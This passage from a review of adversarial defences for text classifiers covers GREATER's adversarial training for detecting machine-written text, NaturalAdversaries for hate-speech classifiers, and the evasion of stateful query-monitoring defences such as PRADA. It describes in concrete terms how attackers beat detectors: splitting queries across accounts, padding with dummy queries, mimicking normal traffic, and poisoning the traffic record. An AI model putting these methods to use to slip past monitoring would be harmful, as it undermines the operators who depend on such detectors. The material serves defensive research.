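GREATER was trained only against its own adversary, so the results for the other attacks are good evidence that the defence generalises. Updating the adversary throughout training was essential. When Li and colleagues used a fixed set of adversarial texts instead, paraphrasing still succeeded 34.1% of the time after the same number of passes.

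The paper's headline gain of 0.67 percentage points over the best earlier defence, OUTFOX, understates the improvement. It is based on GREATER's average over all attacks, whereas OUTFOX was tested only on the simpler ones, such as paraphrasing. On those simpler attacks, GREATER's average was 1.8% and OUTFOX's was 6.2%.

GREATER remains vulnerable to the attack it trained against, which succeeded on 46.1% of texts. That attack needed about 191 queries per text instead of 63, so query limits would help. The other attacks in the table are older or simpler, so the low average is weak evidence of how GREATER would perform against an attacker who uses the strongest available method.

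These success rates also cover only machine-written texts, so a classifier that labelled everything machine-written would get a perfect score. Accuracy on German and Urdu texts, which also counts mistakes about human writing, rose from 62.2% without a defence to 69.6% with GREATER. This suggests that GREATER does more than label extra texts as machine-written, but a classifier with this accuracy would still wrongly label many people's writing as machine-written.

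Generated texts can also reveal weaknesses that nobody has attacked yet. *NaturalAdversaries*, the framework that builds texts around a classifier's most influential words, uses GPT-2 to generate each text for the opposite label. For a hate speech classifier, this could mean harmless text built around words the classifier associates with hate. The output doesn't always match the intended label, so people have to label it.

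The researchers collected 150 texts per method and retrained a hate speech classifier on them. They then tested it on HateCheck, whose test cases cover 29 abilities that such a classifier should have. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Source of the 150 texts | Judged natural | Misled the classifier | F1 on HateCheck after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
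| No retraining | – | – | 55.01 |
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 55.59 |
| HotFlip (word version) | 27% | 30% | 55.92 |
| NaturalAdversaries, without access to parameters | 67% | 30% | 55.90 |
| NaturalAdversaries, with gradients | 73% | 21% | 56.69 |

The classifier improved most, by 1.68 points, when retrained on the texts that had misled it least often. That gain is small enough that another 150 texts might reverse the order. If the order holds, the obvious explanation is that natural texts are closer to those the classifier will process in use. On textual entailment, retraining changed the score by less than 0.15 points whichever texts the researchers used. HateCheck measures a classifier's performance on unfamiliar texts rather than its resistance to an attacker.

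### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Systems that keep a history of queries have failed against attacks designed to evade them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted six attacks on image classifiers to four such systems, including Blacklight and the original from 2019. The adapted attacks succeeded almost every time on all four with a reasonable number of queries, whereas the success rate against the best defence had previously been close to zero.

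Fewer defences for text have faced this kind of test. Some newer ones use diffusion models, which learn to reconstruct data from noisy versions, to remove an attacker's edits before the classifier processes the text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reviews three such defences for text classifiers and one for models that handle both text and images. None of the four had yet been tested against an attacker who computes gradients through the cleaning step, as similar defences for images have been.

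Juuti and colleagues considered an attacker who knows exactly how PRADA works and adds dummy queries to restore the bell curve. They calculated that the attacker would need three to ten times as many dummy queries as attack queries. Simple ways of generating the dummy queries failed, but an attacker could do without them by dividing the attack queries among enough accounts.

Liu and colleagues adapted Dai and colleagues' attack on a film-review classifier by giving priority to queries that resembled normal traffic. When the attacker sent 5% of the queries, the detector caught 70% or 78% of batches, depending on the version, compared with 84% for the original attack. When the attacker sent 10% or more, it still caught every batch. The change also made the substitute worse, reducing its agreement with the classifier from 78.3% to about 70%. Liu and colleagues expect stronger attackers to do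 better, for instance by paraphrasing their queries.

A patient attacker could instead corrupt the record of past traffic. When 1% of the supposedly harmless queries in that record came from the attacker, detection at the 5% level dropped from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% did, the detector flagged 62.7% of the harmless batches and only 0.3% of those in which the attacker had sent 5% of the queries. To prevent this, the operator needs a set of past queries from users it trusts, and must update it as honest users change what they send.
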